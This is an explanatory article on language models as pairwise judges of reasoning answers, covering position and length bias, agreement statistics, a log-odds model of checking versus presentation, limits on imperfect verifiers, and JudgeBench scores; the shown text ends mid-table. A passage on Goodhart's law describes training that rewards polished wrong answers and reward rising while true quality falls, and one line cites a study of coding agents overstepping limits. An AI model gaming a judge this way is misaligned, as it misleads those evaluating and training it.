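# Pairwise judging of reasoning answers by language models: correctness against presentation

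## How a pairwise judge works and what it should decide

A pairwise judge is a language model that reads a question and two responses to it, then decides which response is better. Companies and researchers use such judges to rank and train language models, mostly because human readers are slow and expensive. The choice between two travel blog posts is largely a matter of taste, but a reasoning response works through steps to a conclusion in mathematics, logic, science or code, and that conclusion can be right or wrong. A reasoning response is correct if its final answer is true and, where it matters, each step is valid. Its presentation is everything that can change without affecting correctness, such as length, layout and tone. When a judge picks the correct response, the verdict alone doesn't show whether it did so because the response was correct or because it was longer.

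The practice dates from 2023. A few groups were already trying it when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the first systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, 20 of them on mathematics and reasoning, and ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. Then they had GPT-4 and other models judge the same kind of pairs. In their default prompt, they told the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and end with A or B for the better answer or C for a tie.

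Most later judges keep this format. They take a prompt *x* and two responses, *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub>, and return one verdict from a fixed set. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the possible sets, which may contain only the two choices, add "tie" and "unclear", or use several grades of preference.

### What the verdicts are for

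The oldest use of a pairwise judge is ranking models. Each model answers the same prompts, the judge compares its answers with those of a fixed baseline, and the model's score is its share of wins. Two widely used benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, work this way. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) collected 53 published comparisons of this kind and found a median claimed improvement of 7 percentage points, so a modest bias in the judge can be as large as the improvement a paper reports.

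A second use is choosing among several attempts at one problem. Current models often fail on the first try and succeed on another. On Terminal-Bench 4, a benchmark of agentic tasks, GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0 points higher and Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher when one success in five attempts is enough, according to figures in Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. A user gets that gain only if something picks out the successful attempt. One method is a knockout tournament. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), several judges with different criteria vote on each match, and the last solution remaining becomes the output.

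The third use is training, where the verdicts serve as a reward and the model shifts towards whatever wins. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for open-ended writing, in which the judge sees each pair twice, in opposite orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. For coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model compare two attempts at the same programming task and explicitly instructs it not to judge writing quality. A systematic error does the most lasting damage in training, because the trained model can learn it.

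### Comparing two responses or scoring one

The main alternative to pairwise judging is to show the judge a single response and ask for a score, say from 1 to 10. Reward models, trained on preference data, also score each response separately. A verifier decides whether a single response is correct.

Scoring 16 candidate solutions takes 16 judgements, while comparing every pair takes 120. Zheng and colleagues pointed out this growth in 2023, but also noted that scores may miss small differences and drift when the judge model changes. Later measurements mostly favour comparison. Anand estimated how reliably a single judge could separate models given unlimited questions, on a scale where 1 means that judges never disagree about particular models. One-at-a-time scoring with current judges reached between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the benchmark, and pairwise judging reached 0.986. However, the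 pairwise experiment covered only 11 models, and the same model's win rate was 8.6 points higher when the judge saw it first. High reliability also doesn't establish accuracy, since judges can agree on a wrong ranking.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models choose among their own sampled solutions to code and mathematics problems. Comparing solutions in pairs raised the accuracy of the selected answer by up to 10% over scoring each one separately. Their explanation is that a model has no stable scale for judging a solution in isolation and tends to overrate plausible wrong ones, while a second solution gives it a reference point.

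But a forced choice can also create a difference that isn't there. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested separate scoring and pairwise judging on 403 pairs in which one response used a person's history appropriately and the other did not. Separate scoring ranked the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs, tied the two in 35.9%, and ranked the wrong one higher in about 1%. Pairwise judging was right in 89.0% of pairs and wrong in about 11%. Most of the ties became correct choices, but many became errors. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave the two sides average scores only 0.19 points apart on a ten-point scale, yet it picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and many of those verdicts were unstable.

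A comparison also discards information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it combines every criterion into one choice, so a developer cannot see which part of a response failed. The winning response may also be wrong, since both responses can be. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses single scores because a teacher marking a student's proof needs an absolute judgment.

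### A worked example

For example, a cyclist rides 30 km at 10 km/h and returns along the same road at 30 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip?

The first response is one line: "The trip is 60 km and takes 3 + 1 = 4 hours, so the average is 15 km/h." The second looks like this:

> **Step 1: Identify the data.** The outward speed is 10 km/h and the return speed is 30 km/h. Both legs are 30 km long, so the two speeds carry equal weight.
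>
> **Step 2: Apply the formula.** Average speed = (10 + 30) ÷ 2 = 20 km/h.
>
> **Step 3: Verify the result.** 20 km/h lies exactly halfway between the two speeds, as an average over equal distances must.
>
> **Final answer: the average speed is definitely 20 km/h.**

The short response is correct. The long one goes wrong in the last clause of its first step. The cyclist spends three hours at the low speed and one at the high speed, so the low speed should count three times as much. The arithmetic that follows is tidy but relies on a false premise, and the "verification" only repeats that premise.

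A judge using the 2023 prompt would compare the two responses on six factors. Both are relevant. The short one is more accurate, but the long one is more detailed, and a quick reader would probably also think it had more depth. The prompt doesn't give accuracy priority over the other factors, so a judge could follow it faithfully and still choose the long response, with its wrong answer of 20 km/h.

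To reach a sound verdict, the judge has to check the answers against the problem, either by solving it or by finding a fact that rules one answer out. For example, 20 km/h can't be right because four hours at that speed would cover 80 km, and the trip is only 60 km. The verdict should also stay the same under any change that doesn't affect correctness. The 15 km/h answer should still win if the long response comes first, if its headings are removed, or if the short response is padded to the same length. Passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient, because a judge that always picked the longer response would give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

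A judge can also reach the wrong verdict on a problem it knows how to solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 an arithmetic problem about a bookshop whose answer is $280, with one response saying $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged the second response correct. When asked the same question without the responses, it answered $280. GPT-4 was an early model, but *S2J* (2025) found that later models still misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves.

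Weak grading of mathematics and reasoning was one of four limitations the 2023 study listed. The others were position bias, which favours the response in a particular position regardless of content; length bias, which the study called verbosity bias and which favours the longer response beyond what its content justifies; and self-preference, which favours responses from the judge itself or from related models. The evidence for self-preference was thin, and the study left the question open. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour its own.

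### Which criterion comes first

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a judge should first check whether each response follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then whether its style suits human readers. Its example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2" because it attempts the question, even though "Barcelona" is false and "1+1=2" is true. "Madrid" would beat both, however plainly it was written.

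The criteria are strictly ordered, so a lower one counts only when the two responses tie on all the higher ones. Both cyclist responses attempt the question, so the judge should decide on correctness and ignore the second response's headings. If the criteria were weighted instead, a wrong answer could win if it were presented well enough.

Style should count when both responses are correct. Suppose the response competing with the one-line answer had also reached 15 km/h and explained why the slow leg counts for more. A student might prefer the explanation, while an engineer checking a figure might prefer the single line. A judge can reasonably reward length in such a case.

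The ordering leaves some cases open, such as when both responses are wrong. Style should not decide the verdict then, but the ordering provides no other criterion. A tie seems natural unless one response contains more valid reasoning than the other. The choice hardly matters when picking a final answer, since both responses fail, but it matters more in training, where the winner is rewarded despite being wrong.

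The top criterion, following instructions, can also lead a judge to prefer a wrong answer if it is read too literally. Suppose a prompt asks for a number only and the correct number is 15. A bare "20" would beat "15, because the trip takes four hours" on this criterion. Tan and colleagues do not seem to want that result. When they built their benchmark, they filtered out responses that had correct solutions but that an automatic checker had failed over small formatting slips. It is more sensible to read "following instructions" as a test of whether a response addresses the task, including any essential format requirement, such as code that must run in a given language.

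### Measuring a judge

The simplest measure is exact match, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict equals the label. It flatters judges, because guessing also produces matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each verdict appears in the judge's output and in the labels. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose the correct response comes first in 50 of 100 pairs, and the judge chooses the first response 50 times and matches the label on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the correct response came first in 90 pairs, a judge that always answered "first" would score 90% on exact match, but chance agreement would also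 be 0.9, so kappa would be 0.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all labels are the same, because a few disagreements can then pull it towards zero or below despite high raw agreement. This happened to several judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found an extreme case in RewardBench, a public set of preferred and rejected responses. Its standard loader puts every preferred response first, which makes kappa exactly zero however good the judge is. After they shuffled the order, 21 judges had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

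Exact match and kappa must also be computed on the same pairs. On MT-Bench, the same study reports an exact match of 85% and a kappa of 0.51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But if the three verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and an exact match of 85% gives a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap is probably because the exact match on MT-Bench excludes pairs that humans called ties.

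An order swap tests for position bias by showing the judge the same pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. Researchers combine the two verdicts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues declared a win only if the same response won both times, and otherwise a tie. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) averaged the accuracy of the two orders. Tan and colleagues counted one win plus one tie as a win, and marked contradictory verdicts and double ties as errors. Under averaging, a judge that picks a winner at random scores 50%. If it must be right both times, it scores 25%, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. Percentages from different rules therefore aren't comparable. Many papers don't swap the order at all. In Anand's audit, only about 16% of papers that used a judge to compare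 systems controlled the order.

Asking the same judge again and again is no substitute. Buvanesh and colleagues consider pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution and write *p* for the probability that the judge ranks the incorrect one at least as high. That error splits into two parts:

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is the systematic part (squared bias) and the second is the variation between runs. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation, but if the judge leans towards the wrong solution, averaging also makes the error more certain. In their experiments with two small models judging their own solutions, extra computation made the rankings more stable, while the systematic part levelled off. They estimate that the systematic part would account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error as computation grows.

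### Agreeing with people and being right

All these measures depend on where the labels come from. In the 2023 study the labels were human votes. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. This result did much to make the practice respectable. Human votes are a reasonable standard for open-ended questions but a poor one for a hard proof or a long program. Tan and colleagues argue that human voters under time pressure may themselves favour the response that is longer or sounds more plausible, in which case a judge that makes the same mistake gets a high score. When experts in the 2023 study disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its reasoning, they were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases. We can't tell from the vote count whether GPT-4 was right in those cases or merely persuasive.

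The alternative is to take labels from questions with known answers, as JudgeBench does by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. The choice of label affects how judges compare. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human preferences on MT-Bench 84% and 85% of the time, but scored 66% and 96% on JudgeBench.

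## The theoretical argument: why a well-presented wrong answer can win

A pairwise judge can learn about two reasoning responses by checking the work, and it can also react to how the work looks. When exactly one response is correct, a short formula shows how these two influences combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any particular judge:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c \pm s$$

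Here *p* is the probability that the judge picks the correct response. The left side is the log-odds of that choice, which is 0 when *p* is 50% and grows as *p* rises. The term *c* is the evidence from checking, and *s* is the effect of presentation. The sign before *s* is plus when the correct response is better presented and minus when the wrong one is.

On a question the judge finds easy, with *c* = 2 and *s* = 1, the judge is right 95% of the time when the correct response has the better presentation and 73% when it has the worse. On a hard question, with *c* = 0.5 and the same *s*, the figures are 82% and 38%. Presentation therefore changes the judge's accuracy by 22 percentage points on the easy question and 44 on the hard one, where a better-presented wrong answer wins more often than not. In the cyclist problem, a judge that multiplies 20 km/h by four hours has a large *c*, so the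 headings barely affect its choice, while a judge that only skims has a small *c* and is affected more.

Real verdicts roughly fit this additive form. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models compare pairs of responses on 87 separate attributes, such as correctness, detail and warmth, and then fitted a weighted sum of those comparisons to each judge's overall choices. For 19 judges, the sum predicted about 82% of the choices on average. Presentation may also weaken checking, which the formula leaves out. If a judge reads a confident "Step 3: Verify the result" and decides that no check is needed, *c* falls as well.

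*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) provides some evidence for the case where *c* is close to zero. When a judge's own scores for two responses in a chatbot conversation were nearly tied, every judge still favored the longer response, choosing it in 55% to 81% of cases. With *c* = 0, that corresponds to an *s* between 0.2 and 1.45. However, these were general conversations, so the longer response may sometimes have deserved to win.

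A better judge could have a larger *c*, a smaller *s*, or both. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) built answers from true and false statements and added empty elaboration to some of them, independently of how many statements were true. The estimated effect of elaboration on the judge's preference was 1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. It was negative for Claude Haiku 4.5, which preferred the terser answers. Ranking answers by simple win counts identified half of the five best answers when Llama was the judge, and all of them when GPT-5.1 or Opus was. The Opus figures come from a single set of 30 answers, and the task was closer to fact-checking than to following a long argument.

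### What an order swap can cancel

Position bias adds a third term, *b*, which is positive when the judge favours the response shown first. The log-odds of a correct choice are then *c* ± *s* + *b* when the correct response comes first and *c* ± *s* − *b* when it comes second. Averaging the two cancels *b* and leaves *c* ± *s*. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea to a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating competitors' strengths from the results of paired contests.

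Swapping the order of the responses does not change *s*, because each response keeps its length, layout and tone. For the earlier hard question, with a polished wrong answer and *b* = 1, the judge is right 62% of the time when the correct response comes first and 18% when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds of these two rates and converting back to a probability gives 38%, the judge's accuracy without position bias.

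In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) used the same algebra to measure *b*. They had three judges compare 500 pairs in both orders on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive values favour the first response. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B leaned towards the second response by 0.33, and Nemotron-3-Nano leaned towards the first by 0.89. As a check, they showed each judge two copies of the same response. Nemotron's average verdict was +0.92, close to the estimate, but DeepSeek and Qwen gave a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of cases, so their position bias almost disappeared. A judge's *b* can therefore vary from pair to pair, but it still cancels as long as it is the same in both orders of a given pair.

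The stricter rule that Zheng and colleagues used, which counts only consistent wins, behaves differently. If the two verdicts are independent, the odds that a consistent verdict favours the correct response are

$$e^{c-s+b} \times e^{c-s-b} = e^{2(c-s)}$$

when the wrong response is the better presented. Position bias drops out, but the rule doubles the effect of presentation along with the evidence from checking. In the hard example, the correct response wins both times in 11% of cases, the wrong one wins both times in 31%, and the rest are ties. So 73% of the consistent verdicts are wrong. Xu and colleagues saw the practical side of this with their biased judges. A majority vote over both orders found 61% of the best answers, the same as without the swap, while a correction for length raised the figure to 85%.

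It might seem that enough comparisons would reveal *s*, so that evaluators could subtract it. Xu and colleagues prove that this is impossible if each response has its own unknown quality *q* and a fixed presentation feature *x*, such as being elaborate or terse. Their model for the log-odds that response A, shown first, beats response B is

$$(q_A - q_B) + w(x_A - x_B) + b$$

where *w* is the judge's taste for the feature. Now add any number δ to the quality of every elaborate response and subtract δ from *w*. Every predicted verdict stays the same. A judge that overrates elaborate answers and a judge that correctly recognises elaborate answers as better produce identical data. Collecting 26 times as many comparisons gave the researchers no additional information about *w*.

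Either trusted labels or a controlled rewrite can separate the explanations. A controlled rewrite compares a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so the quality terms cancel and only *w* and *b* remain. Swapping the order of the two versions then removes *b*.

Adding judges with the same preferences helps no more than rerunning one judge. If nine judges vote independently and each is right 38% of the time, the majority is right only 22% of the time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) similarly warns that when judges share blind spots, adding votes can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted.

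### When presentation is a useful cue

A careful solver may also write more carefully, in which case a judge that ignores presentation discards information, and *s* is not the pure error it has so far appeared to be. Suppose 70% of polished answers and 50% of plain answers are right, independently of each other. In a pair with one of each, the probability that only the polished answer is right is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the probability that only the plain answer is right is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. When exactly one is right, it is the polished one 70% of the time, so a judge that can't do the mathematics at all should choose the polished answer.

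How well verbosity predicts the preferred answer depends on where the pairs come from. Cao and colleagues tested simple rules against the labels of 17 datasets. Picking the more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, but 27% on PPE Best-of-K. Picking the response that language models judged more correct matched the label more often than chance on all 17 datasets.

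The formula shows how this variation affects a judge's overall accuracy. The table compares a judge that ignores presentation with one that has *s* = 1.

| How often the correct response is the better presented | Easy question, *s* = 0 | Easy question, *s* = 1 | Hard question, *s* = 0 | Hard question, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 69% |
| 50% | 88% | 84% | 62% | 60% |
| 27% | 88% | 79% | 62% | 50% |

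When the better-presented answer is correct 70% of the time, using presentation as a cue raises the judge's accuracy by seven points on hard questions and barely changes it on easy ones. When that figure is 27%, the same habit lowers accuracy on hard questions to about chance. Presentation can therefore help most where the judge can't check the work, but a misleading cue also does the most damage there, and without labels the judge can't distinguish the two cases.

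A cue that helps a judge compare answers from different models can be useless when both answers come from the same model. Suppose the 70% figure comes from a model that always formats its answers neatly, and the 50% figure from a weaker model that never does. A judge can then tell from the formatting which model wrote each answer, and the stronger model's answer is more likely to be right. If both answers come from the stronger model, both are neatly formatted, and any small remaining difference in layout may be unrelated to which is right. Tan and colleagues used single-model pairs in JudgeBench partly to leave judges fewer stylistic clues. A judge choosing among several attempts by one model is in the same position.

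Giving the neat model credit for its usual reliability raises a separate objection when the purpose is to rank models. A judge that does this may choose correctly more often, but it also awards that model wins on questions it got wrong. The ranking then depends partly on an assumed difference in ability, which is what it is supposed to measure.

Training weakens the cue further. Suppose there are equal numbers of polished answers, 70% of them right, and plain answers, 50% of them right. If training on a judge's verdicts makes four fifths of the plain answers polished without correcting any of them, 61% of polished answers are right, and the cue picks the correct response in 61% of mixed pairs instead of 70%. Once every answer is polished, the cue can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the share of right answers is still 60%, as it was at the start.

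This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that human raters, reward models and language-model judges all fail in this way under enough optimisation. It cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which training against a fixed reward model kept raising the reward, while true quality rose at first and then fell. Evidence from checking an answer is harder to weaken in this way, because the simplest way to pass a sound check is to be correct.

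### Is checking easier than solving?

If a judge could always check answers easily, *c* would be large and most of this argument would matter little. There are good reasons to expect checking to be easier than solving. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a solution as a chain of deductions from a starting point to a conclusion. A solver has to find a whole chain that is valid, while a checker only has to test the steps it is given. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes a similar point about factual knowledge, where recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it.

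*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes the relationship more exact. If a question has one correct answer, anyone who can solve it can also check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own. Someone who can only check answers may have to test candidates one by one to find the right one. Solving is therefore harder than checking if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Choosing between two answers is easier still, because if exactly one is right, it is enough to rule out the other, as the 60 km limit does in the cyclist example.

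A judge can also learn to check answers without becoming good at solving the problems. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for reward models that derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can learn to distinguish correct from incorrect responses while its chance of producing a correct one rises by no more than a constant factor. The paper's example is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is simpler than finding one, which may take a very long search.

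Checking loses its advantage over solving when the answer includes nothing that makes it easy to verify. If the answer to a long counting problem is only a number, the judge may have to count again. A claim that a route is the shortest possible is much harder to check than a claim that it is under 100 km. When many answers are acceptable, solving can even be easier than checking. For example, anyone can write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of connections, but it can be difficult to decide whether two given networks have the same structure.

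Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on a more pessimistic premise, that a model which can't reliably solve a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives limited evidence against this. Three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems, human annotators marked each step, and the models then checked their own steps. The models consistently checked a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this is a low bar, because a checker that approved every step would score exactly the share written correctly. The result shows that the models could detect some of their own errors, but not whether they could detect the one that decides a verdict.

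The opposite failure is also common. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) is about cases where a model produces a correct response among several attempts, but the available judges and reward models fail to pick it out.

### What is proved about imperfect judges

Some limits hold whatever the source of a judge's errors. Suppose a model keeps generating answers until a verifier accepts one. Let *a* be the share of its answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The odds that the accepted answer is right are

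$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

If 20% of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the accepted answer is right 71% of the time. More attempts make it more likely that the verifier accepts something, but they don't change the 71%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) establishes such a ceiling for any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers. In its coding experiments, the best number of attempts was often below ten once the harm of accepting wrong programs was counted.

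A stricter verifier usually lowers both *t* and *f*. The verifier's ROC curve plots *t* against *f* as its strictness changes, and *ROC-n-reroll* proves that the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both this method and picking the highest-scoring answer from a fixed number of attempts. If wrong answers become more convincing, *f* rises and the ceiling falls, even when the solver and the verifier are as capable as before.

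A different theorem concerns how much human labelling a judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider an evaluator who wants to know one model's average score. The evaluator has a few true labels and an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, and uses the labels to correct the judge's bias. They prove that the verdicts are worth at most a doubling of the true labels, under these assumptions:

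- The true score of each answer and the judge's verdict on it are both binary, such as right or wrong.
- The evaluator samples the questions independently from one distribution.
- The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average.
- The judge agrees with the true score at least half the time, but no more often than the model scores a success.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and the judge misjudges 20. Even if the judge rejects all 20 wrong answers, it also rejects 20 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. In general, the judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true scores. In this example ρ² is 0.375, so 100 labels with the judge can give as precise an estimate as 160 without it. Under the theorem's assumptions ρ²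 can't exceed one half, which gives the factor of two.

The theorem doesn't limit how often individual verdicts can be right, and it stops applying when the judge is more accurate than the model it evaluates. This exception covers tasks that are much easier to judge than to perform. In an extension for a standard estimator, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to four when the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench with binary verdicts. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

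They also show that high agreement alone doesn't ensure a correct ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could, in the worst case, overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so only a true difference of more than 30 points would guarantee the right order. Errors that favour one model's presentation are dangerous because they all push its score in the same direction, whereas random errors affect both models more evenly.

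Reducing the number of labels by a factor of two can still be useful, and a judge's verdicts can sometimes replace more labels than the theorem's hardest case suggests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that, when the budget for labels is small, a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labelling alone in some conditions, especially when the judge is accurate and the true score is near 50%.

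## How often judges pick the correct answer: tests with known answers

To measure how often a judge picks the correct response, researchers need pairs whose labels don't depend on taste. Tan and colleagues made JudgeBench for this purpose, using exam questions, puzzles and programming problems whose answers a program can check.

### Building JudgeBench

The questions came from three public collections. MMLU-Pro contains university-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplied logic puzzles and competition mathematics, and LiveCodeBench supplied problems from programming contests. The researchers then followed the same steps for each collection:

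1. They had GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, answer each question several times.
2. An automatic checker marked every response right or wrong.
3. GPT-4o-mini marked the responses again, ignoring their format, and the researchers discarded any response on which the two marks differed.
4. They dropped the questions that GPT-4o had always answered correctly or always answered wrongly.
5. From each remaining question they took one correct and one incorrect response and made them a pair.

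Most questions fail the fourth step. GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, and the researchers kept 11 of these from each subject. The full set has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error.

One model wrote both responses in each pair, so a judge can't use writing habits to identify a stronger author, and any preference for its own writing doesn't affect its accuracy. Correct and incorrect responses also have nearly the same average length, at 562 and 561 tokens (words or pieces of words) respectively.

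Two later results suggest that the design works. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a judge that compares numerical summaries of the texts and does no reasoning. It picked the correct response in 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, which is indistinguishable from guessing, so the information in such summaries doesn't reveal which response is correct. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) found that, on questions with images, judges did markedly worse when both responses came from one model and were similar in style and length than when they came from two models. The second result is weaker evidence about style, because the less capable of two models may also make more obvious mistakes.

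### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

The first scores were low. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right. The plain prompt asked only for a verdict, while the fuller prompt, taken from Arena-Hard, had the judge write its own answer and analyse both responses before giving a verdict. All the language models below the first row used the fuller prompt.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
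|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, fuller prompt | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Working longer helped o3-mini, which scored 70.6% at its low effort setting and 80.9% at its high one.

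Under Tan and colleagues' scoring rule, a judge that guessed independently each time would score only 25%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% with the plain prompt, which could reflect some real ability combined with many contradictory verdicts, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing it as no better than random guessing. The scoring rule also explains why several models trained specifically as judges scored far below 50%. One of them, PandaLM, scored 13.1%, mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

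The five reward models in the study scored between 59% and 64%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they were much smaller. The rule helped them, because a model that scores each response separately picks the same one in either order. Four of the five scored exactly 50% on coding, which for them is the score expected from guessing.

### Solving against judging

Whether checking is easier than solving is partly an empirical matter, and JudgeBench allows a direct comparison. Tan and colleagues gave four models the questions without any responses and marked their answers. They then compared these scores with the same models' scores as judges, all in per cent:

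| Model | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | All, solving | All, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 26.2 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

Overall, the models judged answers about as well as they solved problems, and the best solver was also the best judge. But all four models were better at judging mathematics than at solving it, and worse at judging coding problems than at solving them. One possible reason is that two mathematics solutions usually end in different answers, so the judge only has to rule one out. A faulty program may look almost identical to a correct one and fail on a single unusual input, and these judges couldn't run the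 code.

The close match in the overall scores is less informative than it looks. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4o sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and that choice alone pushes its solving score towards the middle. Guessing also helps a judge more than a solver, because a judge has only two responses to choose from, while a model can rarely guess the answer to a competition problem. The coding difference did not last, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini judged the same coding pairs almost perfectly a few months later.

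The researchers then repeated the procedure with Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing the responses, which produced 270 new pairs. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o was the most accurate judge of Claude's pairs, at 53.9%, compared with 56.6% on the pairs it had written itself.

Self-preference can't explain Claude's fall, because Claude wrote both responses in every pair. The pairs are difficult for Claude because the researchers selected only questions on which it is unreliable, and the wrong responses contain mistakes that Claude makes. The pairs were also somewhat harder for other judges. This difficulty matters most when a model chooses among its own attempts at a problem, because its attempts disagree on exactly the questions where it is unreliable. A score on another model's pairs can greatly overstate how well such a judge will do in use.

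### Scores in 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, making about 541,000 judgments across JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench. On JudgeBench, exact match ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% and kappa from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same judges scored much closer together, with exact match between 78.8% and 85.1% and kappa between 0.38 and 0.51. The table shows eight of the judges, with their kappa ranks among all 21.

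| Judge | MT-Bench exact match | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench exact match | JudgeBench kappa (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 96.4% | 0.841 (2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 95.6% | 0.875 (1) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 (3) | 79.1% | 0.545 (13) |
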